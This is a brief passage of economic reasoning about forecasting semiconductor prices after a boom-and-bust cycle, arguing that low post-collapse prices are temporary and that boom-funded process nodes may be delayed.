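A forecaster who took the low prices after a collapse as the new trend would make the opposite mistake from one who kept the old trend during a shortage. Prices would stay low only until the cheap chips wore out or demand caught up. The price of replacement chips would have to cover the full cost of production, and the process nodes that the boom would have funded might arrive years late.
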